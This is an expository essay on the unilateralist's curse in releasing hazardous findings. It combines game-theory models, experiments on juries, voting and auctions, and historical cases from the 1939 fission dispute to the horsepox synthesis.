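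In one game, a prize was equally likely to be in Box A or Box B. *Unilateralist*, Baldava's 2025 computer simulation of the game, gives the rules. Each member of a group privately gets a hint pointing to one of the boxes, along with the probability that the hint is right, from 51% to 100%. The group opens Box A unless at least one member chooses Box B, in which case it has to open B. Opening A corresponds to keeping a finding secret, and opening B to releasing it.

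The equilibrium for this game has a simple form. Suppose each of *N* members chooses B only if their hint points to B and is at least *t* likely to be right. If the strengths of the hints are spread evenly, another member leaves the default alone with probability *t*² when the prize is in B and *t*(2 − *t*) when it is in A. Each silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of *t*/(2 − *t*), and the cutoff must satisfy:

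[*t*/(1 − *t*)] × [*t*/(2 − *t*)]^(*N* − 1) = 1

Two people should each require a hint that is at least 67% likely to be right, and fifteen people should require 92%. In Baldava's simulation, which approximates the behaviour of the real players, the average requirement is about 76% in groups of three and only about 78% in groups of a hundred. The two right-hand columns below give the chance that a group opens B when the prize is in A:

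| People able to choose B | Equilibrium cutoff | Wrongly opens B at the equilibrium cutoff | Wrongly opens B if everyone's cutoff is 76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 2 | 67% | 21% | 11% |
| 3 | 74% | 19% | 16% |
| 5 | 82% | 16% | 26% |
| 15 | 92% | 10% | 59% |
| 100 | 98% | 4% | Over 99% |

A cutoff of 76% is too high for one person, about right for three and much too low for fifteen. The 76% figure is a modeller's approximation, so the exact percentages in the last column are not very reliable. The pattern in that column would be much the same for any cutoff that barely changes with group size.

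Lewis and colleagues attribute their results to two opposing habits. People often act when their own information makes acting look only slightly better than not acting, even though others may know more. They also dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes hold back when acting looks worthwhile. The first habit is usually stronger, so people act too often. The dislike of responsibility reduces this excess when only a few people can act and they know the stakes are high.

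This dislike is a poor substitute for the correction the group needs. The equilibrium cutoff rises with the number of people and doesn't depend on the size of the prize. But in the simulation, raising the prize from one cent to a dollar increases the average requirement by about 4 percentage points, more than adding 97 people does. Fear of blame probably also weakens as a group grows, since more people could have done the same thing. If so, it is weakest in the large groups that need the most correction.

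Being decisive can influence people for reasons unrelated to evidence. *Pivotal voting* (Davenport and Winet, 2022) finds that when people's votes can tip a group into a decision, they vote to avoid a failure to decide, such as a hung jury. An instruction to "imagine that your choice settles the matter" is meant to make holders ask why nobody else has released the finding, but it might make some of them want to settle the matter instead.

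The game also makes the problem easier than it is in real life. Players know the default and exactly how reliable their hint is, whereas a laboratory with a hazardous finding has to guess how wrong its estimate might be. The scenario studies are closer to real decisions and involve professionals, but those professionals face no consequences for their answers. They might be more careful than participants in either kind of study if they had a real chance of causing a catastrophe.

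### Voting to convict with evidence of innocence

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jury model in an experiment published in 2000. Students formed juries of three or six, and each student privately drew a ball that indicated the defendant's guilt or innocence with 70% accuracy. Some juries decided by majority, and others needed a unanimous vote to convict. Some juries took a straw poll before voting.

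Under the unanimity rule, a juror who draws an "innocent" ball should sometimes vote to convict, just as a holder who sees a green light should sometimes withhold. Without a straw poll, jurors with an innocent ball voted to convict this often:

| Jury size | Equilibrium prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 36% |
| 6 | 65% | 48% |

These students were responding to the voting rule. In three-person juries that decided by majority, where jurors should simply follow their evidence, only about 6% of those with an innocent ball voted to convict. But in the larger juries, where the adjustment should have doubled, it was too small.

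If each person is slightly less cautious than in equilibrium, the effect on the group can be large. Six jurors who all follow their evidence acquit a guilty defendant (the equivalent of releasing a bad finding) 88% of the time, compared with 48% in equilibrium. With the voting rates in the experiment, the figure is 79%, so the students' adjustment closed less than a quarter of the gap. For juries of three, the corresponding figures are 66%, 50% and 53%, so the adjustment closed most of the gap.

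Plain mistakes account for about half of the gap between 48% and 79%. In juries of six, about one juror in ten voted to acquit despite drawing a "guilty" ball. If none had done so, the group would have acquitted 64% of guilty defendants. Any other juror can correct a careless vote to convict by voting to acquit, but nobody can reverse a careless vote to acquit. Unilateral release has the same asymmetry, so even if holders understand the theory, occasional slips will produce too many releases unless each holder adds some caution to allow for the others' slips.

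These mistakes also reverse one of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's predictions, that a larger jury is more likely to convict an innocent defendant when conviction requires a unanimous vote. In equilibrium, a jury of three does so 14% of the time and a jury of six 19%. At the voting rates in the experiment, the figures would be 16% for the jury of three and only 5% for the jury of six. Large groups of holders may therefore wrongly withhold fewer good findings than the theory predicts, but release more bad ones.

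When juries took a straw poll, most students reported the colour of their ball honestly and then took account of the result. This is encouraging for holders who can talk to each other. The students had no reason to distrust one another, though, and reporting a ball's colour didn't give away a dangerous secret.

### Leaving the choice to people who know more

Palfrey later studied abstention with Marco Battaglini and Rebecca Morton. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, 56 Princeton students voted in groups of seven on which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each student had a 25% chance of learning the answer and otherwise learned nothing. Everyone earned 80 cents if the group chose correctly and 5 cents if it didn't, whether or not they had voted.

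In some rounds a computer added two or four votes for jar 1, whichever jar was right. This gave the uninformed students a reason to vote for jar 2. With four computer votes for jar 1, an uninformed vote tends to be decisive when several other people have voted for jar 2, and informed students vote for jar 2 only if it is right. So the uninformed students should never vote for jar 1, even when it is slightly more likely to be right.

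| Probability that jar 1 is right | Computer votes for jar 1 | Predicted votes for jar 2 | Observed votes for jar 2 | Observed abstentions | Observed votes for jar 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 8% | 91% | Under 1% |
| 50% | 2 | 36% | 43% | 51% | 6% |
| 50% | 4 | 76% | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| 56% | 0 | 0% | 7% | 73% | 20% |
| 56% | 2 | 33% | 30% | 63% | 6% |
| 56% | 4 | 73% | 58% | 38% | 4% |

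The last row is better evidence than the first that students consider when their vote matters. In the first row, students who know nothing and think both jars equally likely may abstain just because they have no opinion. In the last row, a student who went by the odds alone would have voted for jar 1, but 58% voted for jar 2 and only 4% for jar 1.

Even the last row has a simpler explanation. Students could see that the computer's votes were uninformative and may have voted for jar 2 just to cancel them. That strategy produces roughly the right behaviour here without any inference about what the informed students know. It wouldn't help a holder, because there are no biased votes to cancel under the unilateral release rule.

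Some uninformed students voted when they should have abstained because one jar was slightly more likely. With no computer votes, raising the probability of jar 1 from 50% to 56% increased the share of uninformed students voting for it from under 1% to 20%. Most of the increase came from one session, where the share was 30%, and the increase shrank over the ten rounds. A holder deciding whether to release a finding gets no practice rounds, so the students' early behaviour is a better guide than their later behaviour.

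The experiment gives some reason to expect that holders who know they are ignorant will mostly leave the decision to others. It is less informative about a holder whose own estimate is favourable, because all 422 informed choices came from students who knew the answer for certain, and all of them rightly followed their information. It is harder to act against good but imperfect evidence, as the jurors with an innocent ball had to do.

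### Jars of coins and oil leases

People new to a problem appear to do worse in auctions. In a 1983 experiment that Thaler describes, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson asked business students to bid on jars of coins and other small objects. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average.

On average, these students' estimates were more than a third too low, yet the winners still overpaid. Similarly, people who tend to overestimate hazards could still release too many harmful findings if their estimates vary enough. The students were bidding for profit, unlike well-meaning holders of such findings, but they were new to the task, as most holders would be.

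Practice helps bidders only to a limited extent. In experiments that Kagel and Levin published in 1986, bidders learned to make about two thirds of the equilibrium profit in small groups, but lost money again in larger ones. They seem to have learned a safe amount to subtract from their estimates in small groups, then subtracted the same amount in larger groups, where it was too small.

Professionals can have the same difficulty. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, discuss a 1989 experiment by Dyer and colleagues in which managers from construction firms did no better than students. The managers bid for contracts for a living, so they presumably had rules of thumb that worked in their trade but didn't apply them to an abstract auction. Cohen and Li add that the winner's curse in the laboratory persists despite high stakes, public information and moderate experience, and fades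 only among extremely experienced bidders.

Oil companies had that kind of experience. Kenneth Hendricks, Joris Pinkse and Robert Porter (2003) studied US offshore leases sold between 1954 and 1970, in areas where nobody had drilled before. The companies later drilled many of the tracts, so the researchers could compare bids with what the oil and gas turned out to be worth. They concluded that bidders had largely allowed for the winner's curse. Capen, Clapp and Campbell complained of low returns in much the same period, but both accounts can be right, because a company can make less than it hoped without making a loss.

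The leases are good evidence that organisations can learn the correction. An oil company bids on many tracts, finds out what the ones it wins contain, and pays for its own mistakes. It can hire specialists and build the correction into its bidding procedure, and a company that never learns may run out of money. A laboratory deciding whether to release a hazardous finding largely lacks the conditions that made oil companies careful. It may face only one serious decision of this kind. If it withholds the finding, it may never learn whether release would have been good, and if release causes harm, most of the harm falls on other people.

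### People learn more from what they see than from what they imagine

If people overbid only because they enjoy winning, we could learn little about holders from their mistakes. A bargaining experiment called the takeover game suggests another cause. In the game, a seller knows what a company is worth, but the buyer knows only the range of possible values. The company is always worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller. The buyer makes one offer, which the seller accepts or rejects.

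Suppose the company is worth anything from 0 to 100 to the seller, with all values equally likely. If the buyer offers 60 and the seller accepts, the buyer loses 15 on average. This is because the seller accepts only if the company is worth less than 60 to them, and in those cases it is worth 30 to the seller on average and 45 to the buyer. The offer looks attractive because the company is worth 75 to the buyer when averaged over all values. Every positive offer loses money on average, so the buyer should offer nothing. Samuelson and Bazerman found in 1985 that people offered far too much.

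Charles Holt and Roger Sherman changed the range of possible company values in a 1994 experiment to separate this mistake from a taste for winning. If the company is worth between 50 and 100 to the seller, the best offer is 100, which the seller always accepts. A buyer who ignores what acceptance reveals will offer about 81, because they overlook that a higher offer attracts better companies as well as making a sale more likely. According to Cohen and Li, Holt and Sherman could make people offer too much or too little by varying the range. A taste for winning would explain only the offers that are too high.

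In Holt and Sherman's experiment, the seller was a computer that followed a known rule, so the buyers had no reason to be unsure how it would behave. They still failed to work out what they could infer from its acceptance.

Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa isolated this step in a voting experiment published in 2014. Each participant voted alongside two computers that knew the colour of a hidden ball. If the ball was red, both computers voted red. If it was blue, each might vote either way. The computers could disagree only if the ball was blue, so the participant's vote could decide the majority only in that case. Participants who voted before seeing the computers' votes should have voted blue whatever their own evidence suggested.

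Most participants didn't allow for being decisive, even after practice. When they saw the computers' votes before voting, most understood that a split meant a blue ball. The logic, the computers and the payoffs were the same in both versions, and the only difference was whether participants saw the split or had to imagine it.

This result matters for the unilateral release rule. If a laboratory learns that four competent rivals examined the same finding and kept it secret, it will probably take that as a warning, but it is much more likely to overlook the same evidence if it has to imagine their silence. A confidential register of decisions to withhold might therefore help more than training in game theory, though none of these experiments tested one.

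One could object that participants in auctions and elections reason correctly but have a low opinion of the other players. Nagel and colleagues tested this in 2025 by having people bid against computers that copied those people's own past bids. Cohen and Li report that the results count against the idea that people actually hold false beliefs about how others behave. Participants seem instead to have difficulty connecting that behaviour with the value of the prize.

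### A formula for neglecting what others know

Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin modeled this kind of neglect in 2005. In a *cursed equilibrium*, people correctly predict how often others will take each action but partly or wholly ignore the connection between those actions and the others' private information. A number χ (chi), between 0 and 1, measures how much of the connection they ignore.

For holders, let *S*(*V*) be the chance that all the others withhold when the true value of release is *V*. Let *S̄* be the average of that chance over all the values the holder thinks possible, given their own estimate. A holder who neglects the connection to degree χ acts as if the chance of silence at each value were:

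χ × *S̄* + (1 − χ) × *S*(*V*)

The holder multiplies this by *V*, averages over the possible values, and releases if the average is positive. When χ is 0, this is the correct calculation. When χ is 1, the chance of silence is the same at every value, so it doesn't affect the sign of the average. The holder then releases whenever their own estimate makes release look good on average, which is what a naive holder does when the prior favours neither side.

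Five laboratories that each neglect half of the connection do much better than naive ones. In the example where a finding is worth either +1 or −1 with even odds and errors have a standard deviation of 1, the results are:

| Degree of neglect (χ) | Common cutoff | Bad findings released | Good findings withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.14 | 8% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 16% | 1.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 43% | Under 0.1% |
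| 1 | 0 | 58% | About 0.01% |

So holders don't have to reason perfectly for the correction to be worth making. Half of it prevents most of the excess releases.

Partial understanding can be useless if holders have only coarse evidence. Suppose each of the five laboratories sees a red or green light that is right 75% of the time. Once χ reaches 0.65, which means that the laboratories understand about a third of the connection, it is an equilibrium for all of them to publish on green, just as naive laboratories would.

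The theory fits some experiments better than others. In the election with four computer votes for jar 1, uninformed students who completely ignored the connection would have voted for jar 1 whenever it was more likely to be right, but very few uninformed students did. A single value of χ therefore can't describe people in general, and it isn't safe to apply a value from an auction or a student election to a decision about a hazardous finding.

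### Mistakes in a decision people make only once

Eyster and Rabin's theory assumes that people know how often others take each action. Cohen and Li see a tension in this, because people usually learn such frequencies through experience, and somebody with that much experience should also notice that they keep losing money. The assumption is least plausible for events that happen once, such as the purchase of a particular company or a lawsuit that goes to trial.

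*Cursed rationalizability* drops the assumption that people correctly predict how others act. It still assumes that each person ignores the connection between others' actions and the facts. The theory starts with every possible action and repeatedly removes those that no belief about the others' remaining actions would make sensible for such a person. The actions that survive are its possible predictions, even for players with no shared history.

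Cohen and Li illustrate it with two players who each decide whether to take part in a venture. Conditions are good with a probability of 75%. The first player knows the conditions and takes part only if they are good. The second player doesn't know them, and would gain or lose the following amounts by entering:

| | Good conditions | Bad conditions |
|---|---|---|
| First player takes part | +1 | +1 |
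| First player stays out | −1 | −5 |

The first player stays out only in bad conditions, so entering is worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.5 to the second player, who should stay out. A cursed second player also expects the first to stay out 25% of the time, but treats that as unrelated to the conditions. This player therefore expects an average loss of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2 from entering alone, when the actual loss is 5. Entering appears to be worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = +0.25, so the cursed player enters.

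The second player correctly understands what the first will do and why. Their only mistake is not considering what the first player's absence would imply. A laboratory can make the same mistake by correctly assuming that its rivals would publish a good finding but ignoring the fact that they haven't.

The theory predicts that, under the unilateral release rule, a fully cursed holder will release whenever their own estimate makes the expected value positive. The holder thinks the others will all withhold with some probability that is unrelated to the finding's value. As long as that probability isn't zero, releasing seems worthwhile to the holder, whatever they believe about how many rivals there are or how cautious they are. Naive release therefore doesn't depend on equilibrium or experience, so the prediction can apply to a decision that people make once.

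A rival explanation, called *level-k* thinking, predicts that a holder's cutoff changes with how many steps ahead they think. A level-1 person responds to others who act at random, a level-2 person responds to level-1 people, and so on. In the earlier example of two holders with an equilibrium cutoff of 0.54, a level-1 holder learns nothing from random silence and uses a cutoff of 0. A level-2 holder expects the other to use 0 and so uses 0.84, and a level-3 holder uses about 0.41. A fully cursed holder would use 0 however far ahead they think.

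The difference affects which advice would improve such decisions. If holders stop one step short in their reasoning, telling them that their rivals are naive should make them more careful. If they are fully cursed, the same warning will have no effect, and they will need to be told what the rivals' silence implies about the finding. Experimenters could distinguish the two cases in the games with boxes by telling players what cutoff the others are using.

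### Two weak warnings can make a strong one

Some people who realise that silence is evidence may still not know how to combine it with their own evidence. In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2026) ask how likely a newborn baby is to have a genetic trait after testing positive on two tests, A and B. In their example, 1% of newborns have the trait, as do 70% of those who test positive on A and 20% of those who test positive on B. The tests err independently.

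The answer is 98.3%. Because the trait is so rare, even a 20% chance after a positive result means the test has multiplied the odds by about 25. The other test multiplies them by about 230. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by both factors gives final odds of about 58 to 1.

Piccione and Rubinstein asked students at New York University and the University of East Anglia similar questions, and only a small minority reached the right conclusion. Most used a simple rule, such as averaging the two figures (to get 45%), taking the higher one (70%) or multiplying them (14%). The students weren't paid for correct answers, and Piccione and Rubinstein don't treat the share who used each rule as an estimate for people in general. But the right answer also surprised many of their colleagues who knew probability theory.

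Suppose that 1% of the findings in some field are disastrous. Based only on a laboratory's own analysis, the chance that its finding is disastrous is 20%. Based only on its rivals' silence, the chance is 70%. If these two pieces of evidence are independent given the truth, the combined chance is 98.3%, but a laboratory that averages them will think it is 45%. A laboratory that withholds findings with a 5% or greater chance of disaster will still make the right decision under any of the simple rules, but one that releases whenever the chance is below 50% will wrongly publish if it averages.

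The effect on a whole group can be extreme. Piccione and Rubinstein study a large jury that must be unanimous to convict, in a setting where jurors who follow Bayes' rule would almost always reach the right verdict. Their jurors instead average the probability of guilt suggested by their own evidence with the probability suggested by everyone else voting to convict. If jurors require a probability of guilt above one half, a very large jury acquits almost everybody.

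The same arithmetic applies to holders who withhold only if the averaged chance of harm is above, say, 60%. Even if the others' silence meant harm was certain, it would add only 50 percentage points to the average. A holder whose own evidence puts the chance of harm below 20% will therefore release, and a large enough group will nearly always include one. If the holders instead withhold whenever the average is above 40%, silence that suggests an 80% chance of harm is enough to stop all of them.

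Taking the higher of the two probabilities produces the opposite mistake. A very large jury that does this convicts all the guilty defendants, but also so many innocent ones that it does no better overall than a jury that never convicts. Holders who did the same would keep every bad finding secret, but also enough good ones to cancel the benefit.

Averaging does no harm when good and bad findings are equally common and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. A holder at the cutoff then has evidence for release that exactly balances the evidence from silence. The average of the two probabilities is 50%, as is the answer from Bayes' rule, so holders who average choose the correct cutoff. Many laboratory games use even odds and equal stakes because they are simple to explain. People who do well in those games could still do badly when disasters are rare and one mistake is much worse than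 the other.

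## Do real decisions to publish hazardous findings fit the model?

Real decisions fit the model only in part. The closest match is a dispute among nuclear physicists in 1939, when one team insisted on publishing while others were holding back similar results. But that team was not unusually optimistic about the danger, and it published partly to avoid losing credit for its work. In some later cases, there is no firm evidence that anyone else withheld the same finding. In the rest, those who withheld it had reasons unrelated to the common good.

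These cases can show which of the model's assumptions are true, but not how often holders release bad findings, because a finding that everyone withholds usually stays unknown.

### What happens when an assumption fails

The model assumes that holders of a finding want the same things and disagree only about the facts. If they disagree about values instead, a rival's silence reflects the rival's values and is no evidence about the finding, just as a rival's bid in a private-value auction is no evidence of what the item is worth to anyone else.

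Both kinds of disagreement are often present. Suppose four rivals each see a light that is right 75% of the time and publish on green. Their silence favours "bad" by 81 to 1. If each rival also has a 50% chance of opposing publication on principle, whatever the light shows, their silence favours "bad" by only 3.8 to 1. A holder then needs less caution, but the finding still comes out if any one holder's values favour release, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person. The others will think the release was a mistake, and the person responsible may never agree.

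Self-interest adds to the curse. Suppose a holder personally gains half a unit from publishing first. A naive holder then releases whenever their estimate is above −0.5. With five holders and a finding worth −1, this raises the risk that someone releases it from 58% to 84%, the same increase that an optimism bias of half a unit causes. Even a holder who knew the finding's exact value would release it if that value were between −0.5 and zero.

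The reward matters most when a holder expects somebody else to publish. Let *q* be the chance that another holder will publish, and *b* the credit for being first, which the holder loses if another does. For a holder who knows the true value *V*, the gain from publishing is:

(1 − *q*)*V* + *b*

If *b* is zero, *q* doesn't affect the decision. But if *V* is −1 and *b* is only 0.1, the holder publishes once *q* is above 90%, knowing that the finding is harmful but thinking it will probably come out anyway. Each holder does what they expect the others to do, so they may all withhold or all publish. Better estimates of the hazard don't help here, because the holders already know the finding is harmful and need to trust each other to withhold it.

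A mistaken release does less harm if it is reversible or partial. With five naive holders and a finding worth −1, the expected loss falls from 0.58 to 0.12 if reversing the release prevents 80% of the harm. But withholding part of a finding can keep others from gathering the evidence that would correct a mistaken estimate. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a botulinum toxin that researchers reported in 2013. The researchers left out its genetic sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work against it. The omission also restricted who could study the toxin or develop a treatment. When other laboratories obtained the strain, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

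Finally, the people who hold a finding may be a skewed sample, because those who expect a line of research to do harm tend not to pursue it. Suppose 20 scientists could each make a discovery worth −1, and only those who estimate its value as positive do the work. On average, about three of them will, and the chance that at least one will is 97%, the same as the chance of release if all 20 held the finding and decided separately. But everyone who makes the discovery favours release, so a vote among the holders would be unanimous. A holder should therefore also count the people who could have made the discovery and chose not to.

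The historical cases depart from the model in different ways:

| Case | Had others withheld the same finding? | Clearest departure from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Paris physicists, 1939 | Yes | Fear of losing credit |
| Joseph Rotblat, 1939 | Yes, but the Paris team had since published | War changed the stakes |
| *The Progressive*, 1979 | Yes, but mainly governments with military reasons | Disagreement about values |
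| Mousepox, 2001 | Only according to rumour | The authors consulted others, who did not object |
| Poliovirus, 2002 | No known case | No known rival who held back |
| H5N1 influenza, 2011–12 | No, both groups wanted to publish | Skewed sample of holders |
| Horsepox, 2018 | No known case | Commercial interest |

### The physicists of 1939

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the 1939 dispute from private papers and interviews. Physicists had just learned that uranium atoms can split. If each split released enough neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" In March, after a long discussion with Szilard and Edward Teller, Fermi agreed to accept the majority's wish, and the Columbia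 group asked the *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers. A group in Washington promised to hold back future work, two leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubts.

Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused in early April, and the Columbia group then asked the journal to print its papers after all. Later that month the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each split releases. The estimate led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and may have done the same in the Soviet Union.

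As in the model, one team ended a secret that others were keeping, but optimism doesn't explain why. Joliot's team thought a bomb was many years away, but so did Fermi and Bohr, who had agreed to wait. The French had other reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and his team feared that rivals would publish first and that it would then struggle to raise money for nuclear power research. The team also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as it knew, only two refugees were promoting. An American press release had also wrongly suggested that the main result was already public.

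The French team believed that physicists everywhere were working on the problem, although Weart finds that only Columbia was then doing a similar experiment. In the model, a rational holder becomes more cautious when there are more rivals. But for the French, who cared about credit, more rivals meant a higher *q*, which made delay seem pointless and likely to lose them that credit.

The French also misread the Americans' intentions. Szilard had written to Joliot in February that a cable proposing secrecy might follow. After weeks without one, and a letter from Fermi that didn't mention secrecy, the French concluded that Szilard had probably given up the idea. In fact, the Americans had not yet decided what to do. In March the French published their first paper, which showed that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

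Joseph Rotblat had found the same thing in Poland. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls that the idea of a bomb occurred to him in February 1939 and that he tried to put it out of his mind, because he thought scientists should not work on such weapons. After Germany invaded Poland, he decided that Britain needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. Bostrom and colleagues overstate his role when they write that he "unilaterally triggered" the British bomb project by confiding in colleagues. The Paris team had published months earlier, and by Weart's account its April paper had already prompted the physicist George Thomson to warn the British government.

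The model also simplifies by letting each holder decide only once, whereas Rotblat changed his mind. A holder who withholds can reconsider whenever circumstances change, but one who has published usually can't take it back. If five naive holders each decide twice about a finding worth −1, with an independent error each time, the chance of release rises from 58% to 82%. The 82% is an upper estimate, since people's second judgments usually resemble their first. Rotblat later concluded that his fear of a German bomb had been unfounded, and he left the American bomb project at the end of 1944.

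Secrecy worked better in 1940. Without government involvement, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee of physicists, which held back the sensitive ones. Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates, so that the authors would keep their credit. That plan lowered *b*, and the agreement among editors lowered *q*. Germany's conquest of France had also made physicists far more willing to cooperate.

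Just before Breit's plan took effect, two physicists at Berkeley published a result that was an important step towards a bomb. They had not seen its connection to fission, so they never weighed the risk. A higher cutoff can't help holders who don't know that their finding is hazardous.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small American political magazine, prepared an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Its editors believed that secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons. Bostrom and colleagues present the case as an example of the curse, because only four governments were thought to have the secret and each had decided not to reveal it.

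But their silence is poor evidence that publication would harm the world, because each government had a military reason to keep the secret anyway. Private citizens faced pressure too. Scientific American recounts that in 1950 the US Atomic Energy Commission tried to stop it from printing the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb.

There may also have been far more than four potential holders. An affidavit quoted in *The United States vs. The Progressive* stated that a person with "an unexceptional knowledge of physics" could work out the principles from public information. If so, most of the people who could have published had probably never tried to work them out, so their silence also revealed little. Publication would have done less harm as well, because a foreign government could have worked out the principles itself.

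The dispute was partly about facts. According to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, a newspaper report from the time, the government argued that the article would help other countries build the weapon. But the two sides also disagreed about how much public debate is worth, which no evidence about physics could settle. *The H-Bomb Case* reports that the magazine rejected a government offer to rewrite the article without the restricted information. Publishing the rewritten version would have reduced the risk but weakened a protest against secrecy.

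The editors were not free to act alone for several months, because a federal judge blocked publication in March. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* describes this as one of the few such injunctions in American history. The government eventually dropped the case, and The Progressive ran the article in November.

### Mousepox, poliovirus and the journals

In 2001 the Australian scientists Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues published an experiment that had unexpectedly produced a deadlier mousepox virus. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, they consulted colleagues and two leading smallpox experts rather than relying only on their own judgment, and the head of their research agency contacted the Australian government. None of them objected. Jackson also pointed to four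 earlier papers on similar experiments.

This consultation was a weaker check than it seems. The government had no objection because it found no breach of the treaty banning biological weapons, but that is a different question from whether publication would do more harm than good. The scientists' advisers worked in related fields and may have made the same errors as the scientists. Lewis and colleagues note that another group at the same institution later argued that the result had been predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment.

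They also mention unconfirmed stories about researchers who destroyed their virus stocks after surprising and potentially dangerous results. If the stories are true, several holders may have quietly withheld similar findings, and Jackson and Ramshaw had no way to know. This is the situation in which a holder most needs to consider that others may have chosen silence.

The 2002 paper reporting the chemical synthesis of poliovirus is even harder to assess. Bostrom and colleagues mention it alongside the mousepox study as work that some people thought could help weapon makers, but they name nobody who had withheld a similar result.

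The two papers contributed to the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). It says that if an editor concludes that a paper would do more harm than good, the paper should "be modified, or not be published". The editors also had institutional reasons to act. Campbell (2005), the editor of *Nature*, recalled that officials from the FBI and CIA attended the meeting that led to the statement and that "potential action by Congress loomed large". Michael Hagmann, in the World Health Organization's *Bulletin*, reported that some people saw the statement as an attempt to head off government regulation.

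Bostrom and colleagues suggest that such screening may have helped to lift the curse. It may also move the problem from laboratories to journals, because an author whom one journal rejects can try another. If each journal independently has a 16% chance of accepting a harmful paper, an author who tries up to five has a 58% chance of getting it published. Screening therefore works only if journals share their decisions or nearly all of them are strict. Even then, scientists can share their results at meetings or post them online, as the statement acknowledges.

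### The influenza dispute

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu could gain the ability to spread between mammals. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, the journals' editors asked a US government advisory board to review the papers. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference.

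In December the board voted unanimously against full publication, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports, and recommended removing the details others would need to repeat the experiments. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a voluntary pause in this kind of work. Later that year the board reversed its decision after seeing revised papers, according to Evans (2015) in *Dual-use decision making*, and both papers came out.

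Both groups wanted to publish, so neither had overruled a more cautious rival. Their agreement would have been reassuring if they had been independent, naive holders. Two such holders both favour release 71% of the time if a finding is worth +1 but only 2.5% of the time if it is worth −1, a likelihood ratio of 28. But both groups had chosen to do the experiments, presumably because they thought the work worthwhile, and both would gain credit from publishing. Evans argues that people give too much weight to benefits close to them, such as a scientist's enjoyment of research, so leaving such decisions to scientists, or any other single group, is likely to skew them.

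The board's unanimous vote calls for similar caution. Its members had read the same papers and met together, so their votes were not independent pieces of evidence.

The board's chair explained that people with a legitimate need for the details should still get them, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Such partial release might have been a sensible compromise, but US policy recognized only open publication and classification, as *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* explains, and classification was impractical because the work had been done in the open. The same source adds that editors have almost always published such papers in full. When the only alternative to publication is unworkable, doubtful cases tend to end in release, even if nobody has overestimated the benefits.

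### The horsepox paper

In January 2018 the journal *PLOS One* published a paper by three researchers who had synthesized horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) argued that the work crossed a red line because the same methods could help someone recreate smallpox. KPBS (2018) reported that one of the researchers, Seth Lederman, was a pharmaceutical executive who hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine.

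Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether the synthesis was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist in a hundred pursues research that no one should pursue. If each of a hundred scientists independently has a 1% chance of making that mistake, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. But it is unclear whether many others had considered synthesizing horsepox and rejected it as too dangerous. Scientists who could have done the work may have had no use for the virus or no money to make it. Lederman also had a commercial reason to proceed that most of them lacked.

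The authors could not decide on publication alone, because the journal had to accept the paper. *Horsepox* (Coyne 2018) introduced opposing commentaries by two critics, two of the authors, and the academic editor who had handled the paper. They appeared months after publication, too late to keep this finding secret, though they could still influence future decisions.

### Do institutions already manage the curse?

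Armstrong accepts the mathematics but argues that institutions already limit the problem in many areas, often without having been designed to. A single city could probably afford to cool the planet with sulfate aerosols, but it is unlikely to do so if the rest of the world objects. Countries have learned to negotiate over such matters, and in doing so they would have to share their information and estimates.

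Another of Armstrong's examples is a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on for further testing, even though competitors may have rejected it, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. This fits the model. If the drug is worth −1, at least one of five naive laboratories will pass it on 58% of the time. But if two later reviews each independently have a 16% chance of missing the problem, the drug reaches patients only 1.5% of the time.

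A published finding has no later trials to stop it, so this argument helps little with hazardous research. Armstrong therefore makes exceptions for tail risks (small chances of disaster), under-regulated areas and new technologies. Such disasters are too rare for institutions to learn much from them. Governments in the 1920s were not equipped to control pollution, so nothing stopped the makers of leaded petrol. New technologies often arrive before any rules exist. In 2016, Armstrong named future artificial intelligence as an example of all three.

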